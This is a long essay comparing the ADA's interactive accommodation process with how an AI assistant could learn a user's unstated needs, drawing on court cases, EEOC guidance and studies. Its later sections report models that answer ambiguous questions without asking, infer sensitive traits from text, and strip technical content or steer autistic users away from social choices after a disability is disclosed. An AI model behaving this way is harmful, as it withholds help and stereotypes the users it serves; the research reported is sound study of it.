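# How an AI assistant should find out and negotiate what an individual user needs

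## What accommodation law requires and how far it applies to AI assistants

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Its users need different things from an answer. A reader who loses the thread in long paragraphs needs short ones, and someone listening to a recipe while cooking needs the steps one at a time. Many users never mention such needs, sometimes because they would rather not and sometimes because they don't realize the answer could be different. The assistant and the company that deploys it can change the answer, but to do this well they depend on the user's knowledge of what gets in the way.

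American employers and employees have dealt with a similar problem since Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in 1990. An employee knows which parts of her working day she can't manage, and her employer knows which parts could be done differently. The law calls for an informal dialogue, known as the interactive process, in which they identify her limitation and a change that would overcome it. Three decades of regulations, agency guidance and court decisions have settled a good deal about how that dialogue should go, including who has to start it and who is at fault when it fails. None of this binds an AI assistant in its dealings with a user, but it is an unusually detailed record of how two parties can find out what one of them needs.

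### The terms of Title I

Title I of the ADA deals with employment. It requires unions, employment agencies and employers with 15 or more employees to make reasonable accommodation for a qualified employee or applicant with a disability, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. These terms have technical meanings, and much of the detail comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act in the workplace.

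The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities* (2014) defines a disability as a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, walking, reading, concentrating, thinking or communicating. A record of such an impairment also counts, as does an employer's belief that a person has an impairment, though that belief alone gives the person no right to an accommodation. Whether a limitation is substantial depends mainly on how the person carries out the activity compared with most people in the general population, rather than on what she achieves. Someone with a learning disability may do very well academically and still qualify because reading and writing take her more time or effort than they take most people, so good results are weak evidence that a person needs no accommodation.

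An accommodation is a change to a job, workplace or procedure that gives a person with a disability an equal opportunity. The Americans with Disabilities Act (U.S. Code, 2022) doesn't define the term but gives examples, including part-time schedules, modified equipment and qualified readers or interpreters. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) describes two cases. In the first, a cashier with lupus who struggles to stand for a whole shift asks for a stool. The request is reasonable because a cashier can do the job just as well sitting down, and it is effective because sitting relieves her fatigue. In the second, a cleaner with a psychiatric disability does his work well but has trouble with his company's practice of moving staff to different floors every month. He proposes staying on one floor permanently, moving every two months,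 or having a transition period around each move, and the EEOC considers all three reasonable.

The cashier's diagnosis is lupus, but her functional need, meaning what she needs to do the task, is to sit down. A cashier with a bad knee might have the same need. An employer who knew only that standing exhausted her could have thought of the stool at once, but would have had trouble guessing it from the word "lupus" alone.

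An employer does not have to remove an essential function, meaning a fundamental duty of the position rather than a marginal one, or lower a production standard that it applies to everybody. Evidence that a duty is essential includes the employer's own judgment, written job descriptions and the time an employee spends on it. The employer may also refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, which means significant difficulty or expense for that particular employer. Undue hardship depends on the net cost of the change, the employer's size and resources, and the effect on other employees' ability to do their work. The EEOC also includes changes that would fundamentally alter the business.

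### Why the law wants a conversation

Under the regulation on the interactive process, 29 C.F.R. 1630.2(o)(3), "it may be necessary" for the employer to start an "informal, interactive process" with the person who needs an accommodation to find the right one. That process "should identify the precise limitations resulting from the disability" and the possible accommodations that could overcome them. Under the EEOC's firmer interpretive guidelines, the employer must make a reasonable effort to work out what would be appropriate once an employee has asked. Several federal appeals courts have derived from these texts a duty on both sides to take part in good faith.

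The cleaner's case shows why it helps to identify the limitation before looking for a remedy. Knowing only that he has a psychiatric disability suggests no remedy, or a poor one such as lighter duties, while knowing that he has trouble adjusting when his floor changes every month suggests three. The conversation need not be long. The EEOC advises that there may be little or nothing to discuss when both the disability and the remedy are obvious.

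In *Taylor v. Phoenixville School District* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained at length why accommodation should involve a dialogue between employer and employee. Katherine Taylor had been the principal's secretary at a Pennsylvania elementary school for twenty years, and had been highly praised, when she developed bipolar disorder in August 1993 and spent about three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Her son swore that he had told the district she would need accommodations when she returned, but by her account she got none. A new principal had rearranged the office while she was away, the office got a new computer system, her list of duties grew from 23 to 42, and she received nine disciplinary notices over the following year. The district dismissed her in October 1994. In court, it stressed that the only accommodation she had specifically requested was a transfer,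 which she conceded was not feasible. The trial court ruled for the district, but the appeals court reversed and sent the case back.

The court took its central argument from its own earlier decision in *Mengine v. Runyon* (1997), which concerned a Postal Service employee and a search for a vacant job. The judges reasoned that the process must be interactive because each party holds information that the other lacks or cannot easily obtain. An employer will not always know what kind of work a person with a disability can do, and the employee, especially in a large company, may not know what jobs there are. An employee who wants a transfer must eventually show that she could do the new job, but she does not have to find the vacancy unaided. Even when an employee is not seeking a transfer, the employer will often know more than she does about what could be changed in her present job.

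Taylor's own case illustrates this. The judges named some modest steps the district could have taken: adding duties more slowly, allowing more time to introduce the computer, and relying less on formal written reprimands. Taylor had specifically asked only for a transfer. If she had been required to propose the right accommodation at the start, she would have needed to know already what the process exists to find out.

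The court also considered incentives. If an employer could offer nothing and later attack in litigation every accommodation the employee thought of, it would benefit from her ignorance of the options. Judges may also find it easier to tell whether an employer dealt with an employee in good faith than how burdensome an accommodation would be.

The court put the burden on the employer to ask for any further information it needs once it knows that an employee has a disability and wants help. Employees may have good reasons not to volunteer every detail of their medical records, since much of it may be irrelevant, some of it may be embarrassing, and all of it could feed prejudice at work. Others cannot easily describe their condition. According to Taylor's hospital records, she "lacked insight" into hers and believed that her only problem was "acute stress".

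The Third Circuit held that the process does not require the employer to make any particular concession. An employee whose employer has taken part properly must still show that a specific, reasonable accommodation would have let her perform the essential functions of the job. In *Mengine*, the Postal Service met its obligation by exchanging letters with the employee and sending descriptions of vacant positions. If no accommodation is possible, the employer only has to say so, although it can seldom know this before it has looked for one.

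### How current the guidance is

The EEOC issued its guidance on 17 October 2002, replacing a 1999 version. Congress amended the Act in 2008, and the guidance now opens with a notice that it predates the change. The amendments kept the basic definition of disability but changed how courts and employers should interpret it, as the EEOC explained in the Federal Register's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities* (2011). "Substantially limits" is no longer a demanding standard, and deciding whether somebody has a disability should not need extensive analysis. Both rules were still in the July 2024 edition of the EEOC's regulations.

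Part of *Taylor* is out of date for the same reason. The court had to ask whether Taylor was still substantially limited while she took lithium, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the effects of treatment count. The regulation now disregards the benefits of treatment and lists bipolar disorder among the conditions that should easily qualify. The amendments made it easier to qualify but left the interactive process unchanged. The regulation's two sentences on that process appear in the 2014 edition in practically the same words that the court quoted in 1999.

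The 2002 guidance states that it remains in effect until the EEOC rescinds or supersedes it, and the agency's page for it carries no notice of withdrawal. The EEOC has been withdrawing other documents, however. In January 2026 it voted to rescind its anti-harassment guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* reports ten pending items for 2026 and highlights those on workforce data reports and the rules on pregnant workers. The National Law Review adds employee selection, affirmative action and national origin. None of the items named here is the ADA's accommodation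 rule.

The EEOC's *Frequently Asked Questions from the Federal Sector about Telework Accommodations for Disabilities* still cites the 2002 guidance for the meaning and categories of accommodation. *New Telework Accommodation Guide*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, gives its publication date as 11 February 2026. The EEOC's answers also say that its guidance is a body of informed judgment and that courts might not defer to it. The 2002 guidance is best treated as experienced advice, with less authority than the statute, the regulation or a court's decision.

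### What an assistant has to go on

An employer can watch an employee work, read her file and call her doctor. An AI assistant has only the user's messages, the operator's instructions and, in some products, a memory of earlier conversations. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the assistant and sets limits on it (OpenAI's documents say "developer"). When nothing in the conversation indicates otherwise, the assistant follows the tendencies about length, tone and layout that it acquired in training. The assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and rarely knows the user's full situation or how the answer will be used.

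Even this material is incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that users typically do not see the operator's instructions and may not know that there are any. When a ChatGPT conversation is very long, the software cuts parts of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still process. In an application that a developer has built on OpenAI's models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees on the screen.

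Users' requests therefore tend to be incomplete. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the right response depends on. In OpenAI's example, a user writes "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The missing information there is about the task, but it can also be about the user. Suppose someone with dyslexia clearly asks for a summary of a contract but doesn't mention that she will not get through dense paragraphs. She needs an adjustment, which is any change in form, content, pace or procedure made to suit one user. An adjustment is the assistant's counterpart to an accommodation and should likewise preserve the core of the task, so a summary in short lines still has to describe the contract accurately.

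The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published statement of how it intends its models to behave, deals in part with incomplete instructions of this kind. OpenAI states in the October 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and it has since given three reasons: training may lag behind new versions, no training can cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

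*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives a rough measure of how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe tested the models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points of the document. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts were also simple, everyday and text-only. The figures support the claim that newer models follow the document more closely than GPT-4o did, but they do not measure how often a model handles a real user's unstated need as intended.

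According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised the text again on 18 August 2026, and the additions included a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The text covers only the model. A user's experience of an adjustment also depends on features of the surrounding product, such as memory and custom instructions.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Much like an employee and an employer, a user and an AI assistant each have information the other lacks. Only the user knows that she will read the answer on a phone between two meetings, or that a migraine has made long text unbearable. But she may not know that she can ask for one step at a time, or for the same explanation without metaphors, just as an employee may not know what her employer would allow. Operator instructions that she cannot see make the options even harder for her to know. They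 also complicate the comparison, because an employer knows the options and chooses among them, whereas an assistant works within limits set by a third party, and OpenAI acknowledges that the developer's goals and the user's may not align.

Reluctance to disclose also carries over from the workplace to AI assistants, though some of the reasons change. A medical history is as irrelevant to most requests in a chat window as it is to most requests for a stool at work, and disclosing it can be just as embarrassing. Users have less reason to fear a prejudiced supervisor, but they may worry about what a company stores. Nothing suggests that people who cannot put their difficulty into words find it easier to do so for a machine.

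The comparison fails most obviously as a matter of law, because Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act binds only employers, employment agencies and labor organizations. It doesn't require an assistant to go through the interactive process with its user, and it gives the user no claim over a useless answer. Court decisions can suggest sensible conduct for an assistant, but they don't bind it. Some of the rules also exist mainly to settle who is liable, and there is more reason to doubt that those rules suit assistants, since that liability doesn't apply to them.

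The law also reserves accommodation for people with disabilities and lets an employer verify that an employee has one. Most of what users need is unrelated to disability. They may be new to the subject, tired, or reading in their third language. An assistant has no reason to make users prove they need a change such as shorter paragraphs, because a preference is enough. It therefore lacks an employer's main justification for asking about diagnoses.

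Undue hardship limits what employers must do because accommodations can be expensive and can disrupt other people's work. By contrast, shortening an answer takes an assistant almost no effort, and the user can get the long version back by asking. An assistant can therefore often try an adjustment without the discussion an employer needs before committing to one. This doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting files, or to adjustments that remove a warning the user needs. Even when an adjustment is easy to make, every question the assistant asks takes up the user's time.

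The stakes are also lower. Taylor lost a job she had held for two decades, while a user whose assistant misjudges her usually loses a few minutes. The lower stakes are a reason to use a much lighter procedure than courts expect of employers. But they also remove the pressure that makes employers follow the procedure, since a user who gives up on an assistant files no lawsuit and may not even complain.

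Finally, an employer can be expected to study one person's situation over weeks. The school district's staff had seen Taylor fall ill at work, and they had a hospital's telephone number and years of her evaluations. An AI assistant has only a few lines of text from most of its users, and the OpenAI document refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people. At that scale, most users will get the assistant's default behavior, and a wrong guess about one kind of user will recur with everyone who writes in a similar way.

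## Who should start the conversation about a need

As a general rule, the EEOC expects an employee to tell her employer that she needs a change, because she knows most about the need. If she says nothing, and the employer has no special reason to think she can't speak up, she normally has no claim for failure to accommodate. An assistant that followed this rule strictly would do nothing for users who keep their difficulties to themselves. But an employee has to say very little to start the conversation, and the law makes an exception for some people who can't speak up.

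### What counts as a request

According to the EEOC, an employee can ask for an accommodation in "plain English" at any point in her employment. She doesn't have to mention the ADA, use the phrase "reasonable accommodation" or put anything in writing. Her employer may ask her to fill in a form afterwards but can't ignore her original request. If she tells her supervisor that medical treatments are making it hard for her to arrive on time, she has made a request, even if she hasn't suggested a solution.

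Two examples from the EEOC show what counts as a request for accommodation. A new employee tells her employer that her wheelchair won't fit under her desk. The EEOC counts this as a request, even though she has only described an obstacle. Another employee tells his supervisor that his chair is uncomfortable and asks for a new one. He has said what he wants, but he hasn't connected it to a medical condition, so his employer has no notice that he is asking for an accommodation. Notice means that the other party has enough information to fairly be said to know that a person needs and wants help.

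Someone else, such as a relative, friend or doctor, can also request an accommodation for an employee. If a husband phones his wife's supervisor to say that multiple sclerosis has put her in the hospital and she needs time off, he has made a request for her. She can still turn down any accommodation she doesn't need.

### How much the employer already knows

In *Taylor v. Phoenixville School District*, the employee's son made the request. Mark Taylor swore that he had spoken several times by phone with Linda Ferrara, who handled personnel for the district, while his mother, Katherine Taylor, was on leave. On 8 October 1993, a week before she returned to work as a secretary, he told Ferrara that his mother would need accommodations because of her bipolar disorder, but he didn't say which ones.

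The district knew a good deal by then. Ferrara and the new principal had watched Katherine Taylor fall ill at work and were so worried that they had someone call her son. In September the hospital sent the district the name of one of her doctors and a phone number for questions. Ferrara wrote to the superintendent that a psychiatric practice would monitor Taylor's lithium levels and that her first week back should be gradual. The district also required a doctor's note before it let her return. Ferrara and the principal later swore that they hadn't known the diagnosis, but the Third Circuit did not think they needed to. They knew that she had serious psychiatric problems, that she had spent about three weeks in the hospital, and whom to contact for more information.

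The court asked whether the employee or her representative had told the employer enough that, "under the circumstances", it could "be fairly said to know" of both the disability and the wish for an accommodation. How much she has to say therefore depends on what her employer already knows. The district knew so much that the family only had to ask either Ferrara or the principal for help.

An employee with the same illness and the same surname lost in the Fifth Circuit's *Taylor v. Principal Financial Group, Inc.* (1996). Mack Taylor managed an insurance company's sales office in El Paso and was on probation for recruiting too few agents. At his annual review in April 1993, after his supervisor had criticized his work, he said he had bipolar disorder. He asked the supervisor to find out about it from the company's medical staff so they could talk. He testified that he also asked for lower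 objectives and less pressure. The supervisor, who had barely heard of the illness, asked whether he was all right, and Taylor answered, "Yeah. I guess." The next day he sent an optimistic email about his sales targets. He entered the hospital in July and did not return to work.

The Fifth Circuit ruled for the employer on two grounds. First, Taylor had disclosed a disability but no limitation, and the ADA requires employers to accommodate limitations. The judges reasoned that an assembly-line worker with impaired hearing may need no help, while a telephone operator with the same impairment may well need it. They thought it better policy for employers to presume that an employee's disability isn't limiting. Second, the judges found Taylor's request for lower objectives and less pressure too indefinite. They held that when a disability and its effects aren't obvious, the employee or his doctor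 must identify both and suggest an accommodation.

The Third Circuit cited Mack Taylor's case as an example of insufficient notice because nothing in his behavior had suggested an illness and he couldn't confirm having asked for any sort of help. The second reason is a little unfair to him, since he couldn't remember using the word "help" but did ask for two changes and a further conversation. The two employees differ more clearly in what their employers had seen. Almost anybody who is asked "Are you all right?" says yes. The courts also disagree about how much an employee must bring to the first conversation, since the Third Circuit saw no sense in demanding a finished proposal before the dialogue began.

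### Three conditions for starting unasked

The EEOC makes an exception to the rule that the employee asks first. An employer should start the interactive process without a request if it knows that an employee has a disability and knows, or has reason to know, that the disability is causing her problems at work and prevents her from asking. In the EEOC's example, a law firm messenger with an intellectual disability keeps mixing up messages for "R. Miller" and "T. Miller". His employer knows that he can't ask for an accommodation, so it asks him about the mistakes and suggests spelling out the first names. He thinks that would be better, so the receptionist starts writing the full names. If he had said he didn't need an accommodation, the employer would have met its obligation.

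The first condition requires actual knowledge of the disability, so a supervisor who only suspects one has no duty to act on that suspicion. This is consistent with the Fifth Circuit's concern about stereotypes.

For the second, it is enough that the employer has good reason to connect the illness with the problems at work. Katherine Taylor had done good work for twenty years before she had a psychotic episode and then made a series of errors, and her employer could hardly have missed the sequence. Mack Taylor's supervisor had complained about his recruiting for months before hearing of any illness, so he had much less reason to link the two.

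The third condition is the narrowest, because the disability itself must prevent the employee from asking. It excludes an employee who is too embarrassed to ask, and one who doesn't know that a receptionist could write out first names. Mack Taylor wouldn't have met it, since he raised his illness himself. Katherine Taylor had little insight into her condition when she entered the hospital, but she was able to request a transfer the following March. Her son had spoken for her anyway, so the court didn't need the exception.

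An employer is allowed to ask in many more situations than these. The EEOC lets an employer ask any employee with a known disability whether she needs an accommodation when the employer reasonably believes she may need one, for instance before sending a deaf employee on a business trip.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the exception in *Barnett v. U.S. Air, Inc* (2000). The court held that employers must take part in the interactive process once they have notice, and that an employer that knows of a disability must help start the process if the employee is unable to ask. It also quoted with approval a more generous formula from the Seventh Circuit, under which an employer should try to help anyone who seems to need a change "but doesn't know how to ask for it". Unlike the EEOC's third condition, that formula would help people who are merely unaware of their options. The Supreme Court ruled on other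 parts of the case in 2002, and the EEOC's view is that this ruling did not change the interactive process.

A recent case suggests that employees can't rely much on the exception. *Jones v. Henhouse Incorporated*, decided in the District of Arizona on 21 January 2025, concerned a restaurant that hired Sierra Jones as a hostess in 2016 after she volunteered there through a school program for students with special needs. The owners knew of her learning disability. Her mother testified that she warned one of them that Jones couldn't calculate waiting times and would need more time and explanation, and that the owner replied that Jones would be "fine". Jones lost the job that September. The restaurant described repeated emotional breakdowns and a final shift on which she locked herself in the bathroom, crying. Jones denied this and testified that the restaurant let her go because its busy season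 was coming.

Jones argued that her employer should have started the interactive process. The judge answered that the process begins "once an employee requests an accommodation" and that she had never claimed to have requested one. The opinion does not discuss *Barnett* or employees who are unable to ask, although Arizona lies within the Ninth Circuit. Apparently no one argued that the mother's warning was itself a request, although it resembles Mark Taylor's phone call. The case is weaker authority than it looks because the judge also dismissed the claim on the ground that Jones had not identified a reasonable accommodation, even in court. Her separate discrimination claim survived.

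The California Civil Rights Department's *Reasonable Accommodation* explains that an employer there must also offer to start the discussion when it becomes aware of a possible need, even if the employee is able to ask. The employer may become aware through a third party, by observation, or because an employee has used up her leave and still needs help. A conversation like the one Jones's mother described would very probably have been enough to trigger that duty.

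### Why people wait, and why they might be left to

There are good reasons to let people speak first. An employee may prefer to manage alone or not discuss her health at work, and an employer who raises the subject takes that choice away from her. The employer may also be wrong to think she needs help. Presuming that a disabled employee can do her job protects her from colleagues who would lighten her duties because of a diagnosis, and she usually knows best what she needs.

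But people also stay silent for other reasons. Merlini's *Focusing on Nonapparent Disabilities* (2023) reported that one in six American workers has a disability that others can't readily see, and that almost half of those workers don't disclose it to their employer. Signal49's *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*, a Canadian survey of 1,000 working-age adults in the winter of 2024–25, found a higher rate of disclosure, with 70.7% of those with jobs having told their current employer about their disability. Part of the gap may be because Merlini's figure covers only disabilities that don't show, which are the easiest to keep quiet about.

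The Institute for Work & Health's *Nearly half of workers with disabilities hide impact of health condition* (2026) points out that workers may tell an employer about a condition but hide how much it affects their work, for fear of stigma. Some workers say nothing because their condition currently has little effect on their work. The first kind of silence is more worrying for anyone trying to help, because it hides the functional need.

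Among the people in Signal49's survey who kept quiet, 47.4% were afraid of being treated differently. BenefitsPRO's *Nearly 60% of employees identify with a disability but fear disclosure* (2025) covers a survey by Inclusively, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, in which employees also said they didn't know what could help or how to request it. Thirty-six percent were unaware of any workplace resources for their disability, so they probably had little real choice about whether to ask.

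People speak up when they have to. About half of Signal49's respondents gave the need for an accommodation as a reason for disclosing, and about half gave problems with their performance, which suggests that many wait until something has gone wrong. *Disclosing non-visible disabilities in educational workplaces*, a review of earlier studies, describes employees who told only a few trusted co-workers, and reports that people who felt supported and secure were more likely to disclose. Requests may be getting more common. In Understood.org's *2026 Neurodiversity at Work Survey*, a poll of over 2,000 American adults, 33% had at some time asked an employer for an accommodation, up from 24% in 2024.

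These figures describe what people tell employers and colleagues, and users may behave differently with an assistant. Fear probably keeps fewer of them quiet. But not knowing what they can ask for may be an even bigger obstacle than at work, where people can see what arrangements their colleagues have.

### A rule for assistants

An assistant should treat any plain sign of difficulty as a request, such as "I got lost halfway through" or "too much". The user does not need a medical reason, so even a man whose chair is uncomfortable would qualify. A relative's word should count too, as when a woman explains that her father will read the answer and that he gives up on long paragraphs.

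An assistant should respond to a vague request like Mack Taylor's more generously than the Fifth Circuit did. A company has some reason to insist on details, because lowering a manager's sales targets costs it money. An assistant can try a lighter version of an answer or ask what was too much.

An assistant should still keep the court's distinction between a disability and a limitation. A user who mentions in passing that she has ADHD, while asking for a packing list, has disclosed a condition but hasn't said that long lists are a problem. An assistant that responds by simplifying everything makes the assumption the judges warned against. If she adds that she loses track after the third item, she has disclosed a limitation, and the assistant can adjust the list to suit.

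The three conditions should be looser when an assistant is deciding whether to raise a need unasked. The assistant should have reason to know that something is getting in the user's way, which keeps the second condition, but it doesn't have to know of a disability. Instead of the third condition, it should be enough that the user is unlikely to raise the matter, whether because she is embarrassed, doesn't know that the answer could be different, or can't put the trouble into words. This standard is close to California's rule and the Seventh Circuit's formula. An assistant that offers to break an answer into steps risks only wasting a moment of the user's time, whereas an employer might reasonably object that so loose a standard would expose it to lawsuits over needs it had failed to spot.

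The assistant should see an actual sign of trouble before it offers help. A user who gets an offer after every message will soon find it tiresome, and an offer based on a guess about her abilities can be insulting. If she declines, the assistant should drop the matter, as the EEOC allows an employer to do, unless something new happens.

An operator could reduce some of the burden in advance by telling users what they can change about the answers they get. This is one of several preparations to make when choosing defaults. The ADA similarly requires employers to post notices describing its provisions, and the Ninth Circuit took this to include telling employees how to start the process.

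### Noticing without acting

A rule like this is useless if the assistant notices a problem and carries on anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that language models do something very similar with ambiguous questions. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that human annotators had labeled ambiguous or unambiguous, and 575 of the 1,000 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

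They tested ten models on the questions under two conditions. In one, the model had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it was asked to answer the question, and another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, which asks for missing information about what the user wants. They ran each condition with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

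When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, the models typically gave one in more than 95% of cases and almost never refused. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying the Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

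The gap is large, but the first figure overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. Most of them also tended to call clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from a bias toward that label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and caught only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. The second condition told the models to answer, which didn't encourage them to ask for clarification. The models, which included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, were also old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the 5% figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement of current assistants.

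Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this, because it rewards responses that human raters find helpful, and raters may prefer being given an answer to being asked a question. They didn't test that explanation. They also studied ambiguity in the question, whereas an unstated need is a fact about the person asking, so the same percentages may not hold. But in both cases, a model's ability to spot a problem when asked to look for one is poor evidence that it will act on it in an ordinary conversation.

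### The lease

Suppose a user pastes a 30-page lease into a chat and asks what it would cost to leave early. The assistant could learn of her need in three ways.

In version A, she adds that walls of text haven't worked for her since a concussion. This is a request, and a fuller one than the woman with the wheelchair made. She has given both the limitation and its cause. The assistant can act on the limitation alone, so it has no reason to ask about the concussion. Mack Taylor's trouble was that he gave a diagnosis without a limitation.

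In version B, she writes only "shorter please". An employer could treat this like the request for a new chair, since she has mentioned no medical condition. An assistant should still treat it as a request, and she is entitled to a shorter answer without giving a reason. The assistant doesn't have to look for a hidden difficulty, since she may just be busy, but the shorter version must still include the cost of leaving and any conditions that change it.

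In version C, she says nothing about the form of the answer but asks the same thing three times. She has made no request that an employer would recognize, and the assistant knows of no disability. But it has reason to know that its first two answers didn't give her what she needed, and a user who has repeated herself twice without complaining is unlikely to explain why. That is enough to oblige the assistant to start the conversation. It can't yet tell whether the answers were too long, too technical or wrong, and how much it may infer from the repetition is a separate question. But it shouldn't send the same answer a third time. If she replies that the answers were fine and she was only double-checking the figure, it can stop asking.

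## Noticing a need the user has not stated

The user in version C, who asked three times what it would cost to leave her lease, hasn't told the assistant what was wrong with its answers. The assistant might guess that they were too long for her, or that she has a learning disability. Either guess could lead to a shorter answer, but the second assumes much more about her, and experiments suggest that models handle that kind of information badly.

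### What the signals can show

When a user repeats a question, an earlier answer probably failed, and any change in her wording can suggest why. If she first asks "what would it cost to leave early?" and then "so how much in total?", she probably wanted one number and got a list of clauses. If she pastes in the same sentence again, the assistant learns little about what went wrong.

Corrections are more informative, because the user says what was wrong. "No, one at a time" is almost a request. But a correction to one answer doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. Someone who wants a recipe one step at a time while her hands are covered in flour may want an essay plan all at once that evening.

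Abandoned steps are much weaker evidence of an unstated need. Suppose a user gets twelve steps for setting up a router, reports back on the first four and then changes the subject. She may have got stuck on the fifth, but she may also have finished, or handed the job to her brother. If she stops replying, a chat assistant usually can't ask what happened, because it runs only when she sends a message. An operator that looks across many conversations may see that people tend to stop at step five. That is a good reason to rewrite the step, but the operator still can't tell why any particular user stopped.

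Users' remarks about their time, their device or how they will read the answer are often the most useful evidence of an unstated need, though they go out of date quickly. If a user mentions that she is on her phone, has five minutes or will be reading the answer aloud, the assistant can adjust the form of its answer without guessing what kind of person she is.

Stored preferences can be less reliable than they look, because software may have inferred them wrongly from the user's old conversations. A preference she typed into a settings page, such as "short answers", is an instruction. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from the exported chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users and showed them the results. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the post, and the tool treated a detail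 from it as a fact about the applicant. Another objected, "I only asked you one time," after the tool recorded a single request as a habit.

A prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs a model to list as many attributes of a user as it can find in a conversation, including implied ones, and to give each a confidence score. Even "very speculative but plausible" guesses qualify, with scores between 0.1 and 0.29. The prompt also tells the model to record stable, general facts rather than one-time statements, and not to use the assistant's messages as evidence. These instructions may suit a general profile, but they are a poor way to find out what somebody needs. A model following them would leave out a user's mention of a migraine this afternoon, because it is a one-time statement, and would struggle to interpret a repeated question without the assistant's earlier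 answer.

### Guessing a need and guessing a trait

Guessing that shorter steps may help a user is different from guessing that the user is dyslexic, because the first guess is about a functional need and the second is about a trait. Monteiro and colleagues draw a related distinction between facts that software extracts from a user's messages and conclusions that it adds from general knowledge. In their example, Alice asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She hasn't mentioned her position, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three. An assistant might reasonably consider how formal the email should be, but it doesn't need to guess what her illness is to write it.

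A guess about what a user needs stays closer to the evidence than a guess at a diagnosis. Hurried, misspelled messages could be a sign of dyslexia, but also of a cracked screen, a second language or a toddler on her lap, and shorter steps might help in all four cases. The assistant can also test whether she needs shorter steps by offering them and seeing whether she wants them, whereas very little in an ordinary chat could confirm that she is dyslexic. If the guess about her need is wrong, she can decline the offer, which is less unpleasant than learning that the assistant has diagnosed her.

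Models can infer some traits from text. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even relatively simple models can infer sensitive attributes from the wording of Reddit comments. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what language models infer about people from their questions alone, warns that an inferred attribute can change the tone, length and content of an answer. Other software may then store the attribute in a profile that the user can't inspect or correct. Chatbot companies that sell targeted ads also have a commercial motive to infer traits, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes demographic inference as a working method for profiling users in that setting. These findings don't establish that a model can recognize dyslexia from three messages. Such research also covers age and gender much more often than the conditions that most affect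 how someone reads.

### What models do with a disclosed disability

Several experiments are relevant to what would happen if the guess about the trait were always right, because the researchers told the model about the disability and compared its answers with and without that information.

In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 questions from ten subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once after each of 26 disclosures, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." In one example, the user disclosed a disability by asking how to set up JAWS, a screen reader for blind people, and then asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price stock options. Without the JAWS question, the model gave a full derivation. After it, the model gave no equations, compared an option to an insurance policy and offered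 to go through the mathematics if the user wished. Screen readers can read out properly formatted equations, so the user may have needed the derivation in a different format rather than an answer without it.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Upadhyay and colleagues scored the experiment's 65,000 pairs of answers on how much of the first answer's technical content was missing from the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34. But they generated only one answer per condition, and a model will usually answer the same prompt somewhat differently each time. Since the score counts losses and ignores gains, chance differences can only push it up. To tell how much of the 0.34 is noise, they would need to compare two answers generated without any disclosure.

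Two other results do not have that problem. The reading level could have moved in either direction, and it fell by almost one school grade. People with some background in the subjects also compared pairs of answers, and in 82.4% of trials they preferred the answer written without the disclosure. So the direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is uncertain. Answers lost about as much content when users disclosed autism, ADHD or dyslexia as when they disclosed a sensory or motor disability. This could be because models react more to the mention of a disability than to what it involves, or because much of the score is noise.

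In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a draining day. They collected 345,000 responses and ran every scenario ten times in each condition, so noise is less of a worry. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 15.5% of the time when they didn't mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they said they were autistic. Across the six models, disclosing autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. All six models are old by now. They also had to pick one of two options, which may exaggerate differences that a longer answer would soften.

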